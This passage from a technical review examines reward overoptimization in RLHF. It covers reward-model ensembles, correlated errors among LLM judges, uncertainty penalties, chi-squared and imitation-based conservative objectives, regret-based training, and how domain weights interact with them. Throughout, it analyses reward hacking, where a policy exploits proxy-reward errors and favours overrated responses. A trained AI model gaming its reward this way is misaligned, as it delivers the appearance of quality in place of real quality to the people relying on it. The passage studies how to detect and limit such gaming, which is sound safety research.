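Later work reduced the compute ensembles need, mostly by sharing more between the members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one reward model and reports much less overoptimization than with a single output. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than a single model but leaves no disagreement to measure. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, train a reward model with eight internal experts and then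 merge them. In their tests on a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged version generally led to higher gold scores than WARM or ordinary ensembles, although the gold score still fell after its peak. They warn that ensembles and WARM remain vulnerable when the members share a bias. They trained their gold model on the same comparisons as the proxies, so their evaluation could also miss a bias in those labels.

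### Errors that every member makes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of the error survives averaging. If J members have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between them, then

variance of the mean's error = σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

average disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here is the variance of the scores around their mean. The table gives both quantities for five members with σ = 1. The last column shows how much the mean would overestimate the chosen response's reward, on average, if training chose the highest-scoring of 16 equally good responses and the errors were normal and independent between responses.

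| Correlation between members' errors | Variance of the mean's error | Disagreement | Inflation of the winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.69 |

As the correlation rises, the inflation more than doubles while disagreement falls by 90%. A penalty based on disagreement is therefore smallest where the ensemble is most wrong. Adding members to the ensemble helps little, because the variance of the mean's error can't drop below ρσ².

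A developer can't detect a shared error from the scores alone, as Afrin and Shihab prove in general. If all five members give a response a 3, its quality might be 3 with no error, or −1 with a shared error of 4. To tell which, the developer needs an outside standard, but the standard has errors of its own. If a stronger judge underrates a response, every member appears to overrate it, so the judge's error looks exactly like a shared error. Their solution is to use two standards with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a held-out judge, and to take the covariance between the members' errors against one standard and their errors against the other. Because the standards' own errors are independent, they don't contribute to this covariance.

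They also bound the harm from search. If the mean's error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest-scoring of K responses falls short of the best one by at most 2√(2v × log K) on average. Going from 16 responses to 48 raises this limit by only 18%, while having a hundredth of the comparisons in a domain raises it about tenfold, because the errors are about ten times as large. The bound also covers searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero given what the search has already found. Reinforcement learning could easily break that condition, because each update moves the policy toward responses that scored well, including overrated ones.

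The correlations in practice are high, at least for language models that serve as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority of 100 human labels as the correct answer. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the main dataset their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes worth

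9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are about twice as independent. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, since the three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

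*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better response in 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. On a safety dataset, the three judges had an average accuracy of 71% individually, while their majority vote was 68% accurate. Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of independent votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel was less accurate than the three strongest judges alone, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

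The average correlation between judges can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, this correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the voting rule. For a rare domain, those examples would have to come from that domain, because the correlation between judges differed between datasets.

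Disagreement still has some use. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, most of the responses on which verifiers disagreed were wrong. In a rare domain, a developer could reasonably withhold reward from such responses or have a person review them. But a response can be wrong even when verifiers agree on it.

### Putting the uncertainty into training

Coste and colleagues chose the size of their variance penalty by trial. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it. Their reward model outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single score. They then imagine an adversary who can replace that distribution with a worse one, but pays a KL cost for changing it. The worst case is equivalent to a single effective reward,

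−β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

where the average runs over the distribution, or over the members of an ensemble. When β is very large this is the mean, and when β is close to zero it is the minimum. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with its multiple fixed at 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues use the policy's own KL strength as β, though they note that the two need not be equal.

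They illustrate the formula with ten members. If eight give a suspicious response a high score of 3 and the other two give it −1, the mean is 2.2 and the results are as follows.

| β | Effective reward | Variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −10.6 |

With a small β, the variance penalty gives a reward far below the lowest score from any member, although no weighted average of the members' scores could be that low. The variance is also hard to estimate. With five members, the typical error is 71% of the variance.

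When a developer adds a domain weight, the effective reward depends on whether the weight is applied before or after the uncertainty penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and a response has a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The penalty is 0.2, so the effective reward is 0.8. If the developer triples the reward before applying the formula, the mean becomes 3 but the variance grows ninefold, and the effective reward is 1.2. Tripling the penalized reward instead gives 2.4, because the penalty only triples, which is too little for the extra pressure that the weight puts on the policy.

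This kind of penalty also works only when the reward estimates for some responses to a prompt are more uncertain than for others, so it can't make the policy cautious about a whole domain. If the estimates for all responses to a chemistry prompt are equally uncertain, each response loses the same amount of reward, which changes neither the optimal policy nor GRPO's advantages.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, avoid this problem by changing the KL penalty instead of the reward. They multiply the cost of moving away from the reference policy by the variance of the reward. When the variance is the same for all responses to a prompt, the best policy is proportional to

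π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / (βσ²))

so the policy moves less in a domain with uncertain rewards, even if all its responses are equally uncertain. In an example with three options, where the worst option had the most uncertain reward, ordinary training did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time. With the variance included, this happened 0.15% of the time. They also trained 80 policies with each method for several combinations of language model and reward model, and the variance-aware policies had more consistent true rewards.

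Upweighting can completely undo this protection. A domain with a hundredth of the comparisons has about 100 times the variance, which makes the KL penalty 100 times as strong. Weighting rewards inversely to domain size also multiplies the rare domain's reward by 100. The two factors cancel in the exponent, so training optimizes the policy for reward as strongly in the rare domain as in the common one, although the reward errors are ten times as large. Banerjee and colleagues' theory also assumes that the variances are known and that errors are independent between responses. An error tied to a feature that responses share, such as a source list, violates the second assumption.

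*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies an ensemble to DPO. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into equal, non-overlapping parts and trains one policy on each. It then gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns it, after a correction for scale.

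Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, the other gives them 30%, 5% and 65%, and no correction is necessary. Averaging would make A the least likely. The minimums are 30%, 5% and 10%, which add up to 45%, so PEPO returns A two-thirds of the time. It samples by drawing a response from one policy and accepting it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. Here it needs about 2.2 draws per response on average, and it would need more if the policies' probabilities differed more.

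Training each ensemble member on a separate part of the data lowers the ensemble's reward estimate more where comparisons are scarce. If PEPO's approach were applied to the source-list example with five parts, each member would have 20 comparisons and a standard error of about 0.45. The lowest of the five estimates would be on average 0.52 below the true value, compared with 0.05 if there were 10,000 comparisons in total. Using the lowest estimate therefore reduces the reward for the thinly covered feature ten times as much, without anyone labelling it as rare, but it does the same to a thinly covered feature that deserves its reward.

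Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's guarantee depends only on how well the data cover the policy it is compared with. Ordinary DPO lacks this kind of guarantee, known as single-policy concentrability. Unlike earlier pessimistic versions of DPO, PEPO doesn't require knowing which distribution produced the responses in the data. But the proof treats each prompt and response as a separate entry in a table. PEPO improved on DPO in experiments on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but the ensemble members were small add-ons to one pretrained model. Training them on separate data can't make them independent where they all rely on that model to make up for missing data.

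### Too few labels, or people who disagree

A reward can be uncertain because there are few labels (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because people want different things (*aleatoric* uncertainty). More labels reduce only the epistemic kind. If annotators are evenly split over whether a chemistry answer should list its sources, the estimated share who want sources listed would be about 50%, give or take 5 points, with 100 comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to half a point, but the annotators are still evenly split.

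The members of an ensemble can also agree on a question that divides people. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer formal answers nine times out of ten, and the other 20% prefer informal ones just as strongly. Overall, annotators choose the formal answer 74% of the time, so with enough data every member scores it about 1 point higher than the informal one. That is wrong for one user in five, because a reward model fitted to the smaller group alone would score the formal answer 2.2 points lower than the informal one.

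If the prompt reveals who is asking, for instance through its language, the reward model can learn a separate score for the smaller group. That score depends on the group's few comparisons, and people within the group may also disagree. A minority domain can easily have both uncertainty from too little data and uncertainty from disagreement. Collecting more labels helps with the first, but when people disagree, the developer has to decide whose preference the reward should represent, or train the policy to ask the user.

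*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using the spread of an ensemble's value estimates and the spread of annotators' ratings, and reduces the influence of a reward when either is high. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds. The annotators were simulated, and the other tests used simulated robots. The method also assumes that reward errors grow with both kinds of uncertainty, which can fail when ensemble members share an error, as in the earlier examples, because the error can then be large while the ensemble's spread is small. If people permanently disagree about a question, the method keeps discounting its reward however many labels the developer collects.

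Many estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, flipping 25% of the labels increased disagreement between ensemble members even before policy training began. Banerjee and colleagues obtained some of their variances by prompting a language model to estimate how much a diverse population's ratings of a text would vary, then used them in the same penalty as the variances from ensembles. A developer who sees high variance in a rare domain can't tell from that number whether more labels would help.

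### Can uncertainty show where labels are missing?

Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble's disagreement is a good guide to which comparisons to label next, as it should be if it reveals thin coverage. None of the three selection rules they tried did significantly better than choosing at random. Using reward models of 417 million parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, they repeatedly drew 16 unlabelled comparisons and revealed the human label for the one the rule selected, up to a total of 4,096 labels. The first rule chose the comparison on which the members disagreed most, the second picked a member at random and followed its scores, and the third chose the comparison where the predicted preference was closest to even.

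To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels, treated its predictions as the truth, and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36. Larger ensembles and larger models did somewhat better. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues later found with different pretraining seeds.

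Despite this result, random labelling may not be the best choice for a mixture of domains. If chemistry supplies 1% of the pool, random selection assigns it about 41 of 4,096 labels. A developer who knows that chemistry has few comparisons can label more of them without an ensemble. It is harder to find poorly covered features within a domain, such as a style of answer that the policy has only just begun to use, and a correlation of 0.36 is discouraging for that task.

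None of the studies cited here reports whether reward uncertainty is calibrated separately for the well-covered and thinly covered domains of one training mixture. Gleave and Irving come closest. They compared predicted preferences with human choices on Reddit summaries and on news summaries, which the reward models had not trained on, and described the predictions as well calibrated. But both tasks are summarization, and predicted preferences combine uncertainty from human disagreement with uncertainty from limited data. A prediction of 60% can be well calibrated because people split 60 to 40, even if the ensemble fails to identify which predictions rest on little data.

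Good calibration on average can also hide overconfidence in a small domain. In Ghosal and colleagues' Bodo example, the reward model scored an unsafe reply 1.19 points above a safe one, which implies a 77% probability that the unsafe reply is preferred. But the reward models they tested were barely better than chance in Bodo. If Bodo made up 1% of the evaluation data, such errors would hardly affect overall calibration.

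Testing calibration in a rare domain requires labels from that domain, on responses like those the current policy generates. Suppose an ensemble is 70% confident on average, and the developer audits 100 comparisons. The measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 points, so only a shortfall of about nine points or more would be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise. In the chemistry example, training on those 100 labels instead would double the domain's reward data.

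## Conservative training objectives

Conservative objectives address doubtful rewards by lowering the reward of poorly covered responses or limiting how far the policy can move toward them. A domain weight increases the emphasis on domains that often have the thinnest coverage. If a developer uses both, their effects can cancel or combine in unintended ways.

### A penalty against a weight

Suppose a chemistry prompt has a familiar response and an unusual one. The reward estimate for the familiar response is based on 10,000 comparisons, and the estimate for the unusual one on 100. A cautious developer subtracts 4/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of comparisons. This is two standard errors under the earlier approximation. The penalties are 0.04 and 0.40, so the unusual response is penalized by 0.36 more than the familiar one. The developer then multiplies the penalized rewards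 by a domain weight of 3.

| Estimated lead of the unusual response | After the penalty | After the penalty and the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.32 |
| 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

If the unusual response leads by 0.54, the penalty and the weight cancel, leaving its lead unchanged. At 0.30, the penalty reverses the ranking and the weight then triples the push in the wrong direction. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.30 would have multiplied the odds of the unusual response by 20, but with the penalty and the weight applied, the odds are instead divided by 6. If the developer weights the rewards first and then subtracts the same penalty, the 0.30 lead becomes 0.54, and any weight above 1.2 keeps the unusual response ahead.

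Whether the penalty was a mistake depends on how the unusual response was selected. Taken alone, a lead of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.20 means the response has about a 93% chance of being better. But if it was the highest-scoring of 16 equally good unusual responses, selection by itself would inflate its score by about 0.35, more than its whole lead.

### The KL penalty and extreme reward errors

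The KL penalty is the most common restraint. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when it can protect the true reward. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and considers how often responses from the reference policy have extreme errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

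If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of responses scoring above some level t to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the mean, because these responses score above t and occur c/t of the time. The table shows the KL divergence for c = 10 when the probability of exceeding t under the reference policy is 1/t³ (a heavy tail) or e^(−t) (a light tail).

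| Score level t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can behave almost exactly like the reference policy and get its extra proxy reward from one response in a million. If the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's mean true reward is then no higher than the reference policy's.

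If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the mean true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided the true reward has no upper bound. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except for responses with true rewards between −1 and 1, where it has a large random error with mean zero. The highest scores then come from mediocre responses with lucky errors. Kwa and colleagues, who give this example in a footnote, put the limit of the mean true reward at 0. Direct calculation gives 1, but in either case stronger selection stops helping. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues observed.

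Real reward models looked light-tailed in tests. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, although its scores for random text were ambiguous. The tests also included a search for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The tests didn't separate domains, so they could have missed a heavy tail in one rare domain.

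A domain weight can't cause this failure, because multiplying an error by a constant doesn't turn a light tail into a heavy one. Bounded rewards prevent it, so right-or-wrong verifiers avoid it, though they remain open to ordinary exploits. Standard GRPO also limits the effect of extreme scores by dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps every advantage in a group of eight at or below 2.65. Without the division, a score of 1,000 among seven zeros gets an advantage of 875. DISCO drops the division so that its domain weights take effect, and developers who do the same should clip learned rewards.

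### Chi-squared regularization

The KL penalty averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, so it rises slowly even when a response becomes thousands of times more likely. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes penalizing the ratio itself, through the chi-squared divergence:

½ × average over π_ref of (π/π_ref − 1)²

This equals half the amount by which the coverage coefficient exceeds one, if the reward data come from the reference policy. Of the two exploits compared earlier, the one that started at a probability of one in a million therefore has a penalty about a thousand times larger than the one that started at one in a thousand, while its KL divergence is less than three times larger.

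The paper's method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. It replaces log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), which amounts to using the chi-squared and KL penalties together. At the optimum, the ratio z for each response satisfies

z + log z = (r(x, y) − c)/β

where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For large rewards, z grows roughly in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio can't exceed about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for KL alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

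The three-response example from the theory, with its exploit at 0.1%, shows how this affects a reward weight when β = 1 for both penalties.

| Reward weight | Exploit, KL only | Mean true reward, KL only | Exploit, chi-squared and KL | Mean true reward, chi-squared and KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 0.21 | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 73.6% | −0.55 | 0.8% | 0.26 |
| 10 | 100% | −1.00 | 2.6% | 0.68 |
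| 17 | 100% | −1.00 | 4.2% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100% | −1.00 | 20% | 0.59 |

True reward still rises and then falls, but it peaks at 0.91 at a weight of about 17, instead of 0.25 at a weight of 1.5. Chi-squared regularization can thus make a large domain weight much safer. However, the example favors this method because the good response starts at 10% and the exploit at 0.1%. If both start at 0.1%, a weight of 17 raises the good response to 1.5% and the exploit to 4.8%, and the mean true reward ends slightly lower than it started.

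The guarantee has the same limitation. With n comparisons, the policy's shortfall against any competing policy is at most a constant times

√(C/n) + β × C + 1/(β × n)

where C is the competing policy's coverage coefficient. The second term is the cost of too much restraint and the third the cost of too little. A developer who doesn't know C can set β in proportion to 1/√n. If β equals 1/√n and rewards lie between 0 and 1, a domain with 10,000 comparisons can multiply a response's probability by about 101, and a domain with 100 comparisons by only about 11. A reward weight of 10 in the smaller domain removes the difference.

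If the best response makes up 0.1% of the data, C is 1,000. With 100 comparisons, √(C/n) is 3.2, which is larger than the range of rewards, so the guarantee is uninformative. The guarantee also requires the comparisons to come from the reference policy, and they often don't when developers reuse public preference data.

### Imitation as a form of pessimism

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a game between the policy and an adversary who chooses the reward model. The adversary tries to give the policy's responses low rewards relative to a baseline policy's, but incurs a penalty for every comparison that the reward model fits badly. Lowering a reward supported by thousands of comparisons adds a large penalty, while lowering one supported by only a few adds almost none. The policy therefore does best to avoid responses whose rewards are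 supported by few comparisons.

Solving this contest directly would be impractical for a language model. Under certain conditions, however, the policy can move second without changing the solution, and its best reply to a given reward model is the familiar KL-regularized optimum. Substituting that optimum leaves a single loss:

DPO loss + η × β × (average of −log π(y | x) over baseline responses)

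Here η sets the strength of the adversary. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so the second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating those responses.

Their smallest example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single comparison in which a beats b. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of b and a, and it is lowest when b has a probability of zero. The loss doesn't determine how to split the remaining probability between a and c, so DPO could give half of it to c. Adding the imitation term raises the probability of a to 100%.

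The method's bound on the shortfall is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. One term in the bound is the KL divergence between the competing policy and the reference, divided by √N. If the competing policy always gives a response with 0.1% probability under the reference, this term is 0.07 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.69 with 100.

Imitation also copies labelling noise, because annotators sometimes prefer the worse of two responses and the policy then learns to imitate it. Other comparisons outnumber these mistakes in a large domain, but in a small one a few mistakes can make up most of the evidence about a kind of response. Upweighting the whole loss then makes the policy imitate these worse responses more strongly too.

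*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* raises the more basic objection that the proof needs a convexity condition that large language models don't satisfy. Without that condition, the combined loss can fail in the same way as DPO.

### POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian designed POWER-DL to handle both overrated and underrated responses. Its first part, POWER, keeps the adversary but replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for *weighted entropy*:

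−(sum over responses of w(y) × π(y | x) × log π(y | x))

Ordinary entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. POWER gives each response, rather than each domain, a weight w(y) equal to one divided by the response's length, which discourages long answers. Entropy doesn't involve the initial model, so POWER can move far from that model toward responses that the data cover well. In practice, it trains on length-adjusted log-probabilities and adds a length-adjusted imitation term.

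In the bandit example where one lucky comparison misleads DPO, POWER finds the best allowed policy if the adversary's strength η exceeds about 4.72/(N − 4.72), where N is the number of comparisons. For 100 comparisons, this threshold is about 0.05. But in the example where one unlucky comparison makes the best option look worse than it is, POWER still loses more than 0.2 points of true reward.

The second part, *dynamic labels*, deals with unlucky comparisons. Each label starts at its recorded value and gradually moves toward the value at which the model would stop learning from it. When annotators have compared a pair of responses often, the model learns their preference before the label moves much. For rarely compared pairs, the label moves first, so the model roughly keeps its initial preference.

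Suppose the model starts out indifferent between two responses and annotators prefer one of them 80% of the time. If the pair is well covered and its label moves at a hundredth of the model's learning speed, solving the paper's equations gives a final predicted preference of 79%. With a hundredth as many comparisons, the label moves as fast as the model learns, and the prediction stops at 56%.

A loss weight can undo this protection. Multiplying the second pair's loss by 100 makes the model learn from it 100 times faster. If the label still changes at the same speed, the prediction goes back to 79%, even though the weight adds no evidence.

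Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. They trained the base model on other models' responses and the instruction-tuned model on its own. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following. For the base model, the smaller dataset has about 7,000 comparisons and the larger about 61,000.

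| Model and dataset | DPO | DPO with imitation | χPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, smaller | 18.5% | 18.3% | 11.1% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| Base, larger | 22.5% | 19.1% | 13.2% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Instruction-tuned, smaller | 40.9% | 39.9% | 42.1% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
| Instruction-tuned, larger | 44.2% | 46.0% | 44.3% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL had the highest win rate in every row, and dynamic labels accounted for two to four points of it. χPO did badly with the base model, where the comparisons came from other models and its guarantee doesn't apply. It did much better with the instruction-tuned model and the smaller dataset, and in that setting it beat POWER-DL on another test, Arena-Hard, by 35.8% to 34.8%. Imitation helped DPO in only one of the four rows, although Liu and colleagues found more consistent gains with other models. All of these scores are averages over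 general prompts, so a method could do worse in a rare domain without much effect on its score.

### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case value

Maximizing the worst plausible reward can make training so cautious that useful information goes unused. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead minimizes the worst plausible *regret*, the gap between the policy's reward and the best policy's reward under the same reward function. If every response might be worse than it looks, the worst-case reward falls but the regret doesn't, because the alternatives are worse too.

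For each prompt, an adversary may change the proxy scores by a total of δ. The worst-case-value method, DRO, then maximizes the mean score minus δ times the largest probability that the policy gives to any response. That penalty doesn't depend on which response has the largest probability. The regret method, DRRO, minimizes

max over responses i of (r_i − δ × π_i) − (mean score under π)

where r_i is the proxy score of response i and π_i its probability. The first term is large when a high-scoring response has little probability, because the policy would regret having neglected it.

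For three responses with scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, and with δ set to 1, DRO splits the probability evenly between the first two, while DRRO gives them 70% and 30%. If the scores are right, the true reward is 0.88 for DRRO and 0.80 for DRO. Wang and colleagues prove that DRRO always does at least as well as DRO when the proxy ranks the responses correctly, even if the scores are inaccurate. But if the true rewards of the first two responses are swapped, DRRO's true reward falls to 0.72, while DRO's stays at 0.80. Correct ranking is least likely in domains such as Bodo and Santali, where reward models ordered pairs barely better than chance.

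The training algorithm adds a bonus to the GRPO reward of sampled responses that have a high score and a low probability. The bonus grows as the policy moves away from the initial one. Unlike the other remedies, it encourages the policy to produce rare responses. In a rare domain, it would reinforce a good response that the policy seldom gives, but it would also reinforce an exploit. In the three-response example with the exploit, the exploit has the highest proxy score and the lowest probability, so it would get the largest bonus whenever the policy produced it.

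In experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, a separate, larger reward model served as the gold standard. The proxy agreed with it on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives the highest gold reward each method reached during training, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| DRRO, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| DRRO, bonus for only one response per group | 1.17 |
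| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| DRO | 0.79 |

DRO did worse than no protection, which supports the claim that worst-case value is too pessimistic. The simpler version of DRRO also fell short of GRPO, so DRRO's advantage depends on the details of its bonus. A developer needs a gold standard to set those details. Wang and colleagues used the stronger reward model to choose the initial δ and tune the other settings, but a rare domain usually has no such model. Reaching peak reward also requires knowing when to stop training.

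### Does conservative training make later hacking worse?

All of these methods assume that restraint reduces reward hacking, or at least doesn't increase it. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report the opposite for policies trained in two stages. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on general preference data, at three values of β. They then trained each policy on school mathematics problems, using the mean score of three small reward models as the reward. They computed the true reward from exact answers.

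They divided both rewards by their starting values, subtracted the true reward from the proxy reward, and added up the positive differences over the run. This measure of hacking damage was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. They describe the rank correlation as perfect and statistically significant.

Three points can't support that significance. If β had no effect, the three results would still come out in increasing order one time in six, and in either increasing or decreasing order one time in three. Each setting has one result, with no estimate of how much it would vary between seeds.

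The damage measure has a worse problem. The difference was negative for most of the training, meaning the true reward had grown more than the proxy relative to their starting values, and the measure leaves out all of those periods. At the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, most likely because the measured starting accuracy was zero and the calculation divided by the tiny constant meant to prevent division by zero. An accuracy of 36% would then appear as roughly 3 million. If so, the measure depends heavily on how many problems each policy happened to solve at the start, and the three totals aren't comparable.

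The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, which moves its responses away from the reward model's training data and makes the policy more exploitable. But the three policies started with nearly equal entropies of 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative one gained entropy during the second stage. Its responses were also closer to the reward data. According to the paper's proposition, entropy can't rise with β, but according to the derivation in its appendix, it can't fall. In general it can do either, because a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, whose entropy may be higher or lower.

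The second stage had its own penalty for moving away from the DPO policy, and that penalty also increased with β. Because the runs differed in both stages, even a reliable difference in damage couldn't be attributed to the first stage.

As β increased, disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the responses moved closer to the training data. Closeness to the data may therefore be a poor guide to certainty. It is also reasonable to warn that restraint in the first stage doesn't guarantee safety in the second, which uses a different reward. The experiment gives no good reason to lower β in a rare domain.

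### When the best response is rarely seen

Caution does the most harm when the best response is itself unusual. Suppose that response has a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy and a reward of 1, every other response has a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. If the reward is accurate, training with only a KL penalty raises the response's probability to 96%, but adding chi-squared regularization limits it to 0.9%. Raising it to 50% would require a reward weight of about 51 with both penalties, compared with 0.69 with KL alone.

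The other methods have different drawbacks. Imitation can't raise the probability of a response that never appears among the preferred ones, and tends to lower it by favouring those that do. Dynamic labels preserve the initial model's preferences, which protects existing skills but slows the learning of new ones. DRRO hinders the learning of a new response the least, provided that the policy samples it and the proxy scores it highly, but it also protects less against exploits.

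An example adapted from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* shows when the benefits of that protection outweigh its drawbacks. A safe response has a probability of 50% and a reward of 0.5. Two unusual responses have probabilities of 0.5% each, and one of them has a reward of 1. The other unusual response and all remaining responses have a reward of 0. With 100 comparisons between responses from the reference policy, the chance that neither unusual response appears in the data is 13%. In that case, the reward model has no data to distinguish the good one from the bad one. The table gives the mean true reward with β at 0.1.

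| Penalty | Right guess | Wrong guess | Average if half the guesses are right | Average if a quarter are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Chi-squared and KL | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

If half of the reward model's high scores for unusual responses are right, a conservative objective makes the result far more predictable but slightly lowers the average. It raises the average once more than about 53% of those scores are wrong. Training makes this more likely because it selects for high scores, which turns up overrated responses more often than chance would. In a rare domain, the developer can estimate the share of wrong scores by having experts judge a sample of the unusual responses that the reward model scores highest.

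## Choosing domain weights when reward reliability differs

Before setting a domain weight, a developer needs to know how much of the learning signal survives reward errors and whether the policy can exploit those errors. J measures only the first, so two domains with the same low J can need opposite changes in weight.

### Weights for random errors

Random errors multiply the learning signal by J, at least when training doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the policy is equally good at two domains, equal progress then requires

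w₁ × J₁ = w₂ × J₂

Suppose J is 0.90 in mathematics and 0.43 in science, values within the range that Huang and colleagues' audit of rule-based verifiers implies. Science then needs about 2.1 times the weight of mathematics (0.90/0.43).

Standard GRPO changes this ratio because the signal becomes J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards, as Rad and colleagues showed. If nearly all errors are correct answers marked wrong, science needs about 1.6 times the weight of mathematics when the policy answers 10% of questions correctly, 1.8 times at 50%, and 2.7 times at 90%. A fixed weight of 2.1 is therefore too high early in training and too low later.

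With a KL penalty, random errors also lower the accuracy at which training settles. A reward weight of 1/J corrects this if training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, but heavier sampling doesn't correct it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes a related limit in experiments on two small models with deliberately noisy verdicts, where generating more responses per prompt didn't close the accuracy gap the noise caused.

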